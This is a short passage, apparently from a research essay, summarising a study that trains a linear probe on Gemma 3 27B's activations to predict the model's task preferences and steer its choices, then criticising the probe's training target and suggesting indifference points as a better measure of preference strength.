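Researchers can also look for preference strength inside the network. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a linear probe trained on Gemma 3 27B's internal activity to predict the utilities of 10,000 tasks. Its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the fitted utilities of new tasks, and they tracked the model's choices when a prompt gave it new preferences. Adding the probe's direction to the activity for one task and subtracting it for the other shifted the choice by about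 17% on pairs that were already close.

These results link the probe to the model's choices, but the probe was trained on utilities from a Thurstonian fit that assumes the same noise for every task. If the model picks a task reliably because it has no doubt about it, the fit gives that task a high utility, and the probe learns to predict that utility just as it would one that reflects a large difference in value. Training the probe on indifference points, such as the amount of tedious work a model will accept to get each outcome, would give it a target that measures preference size.
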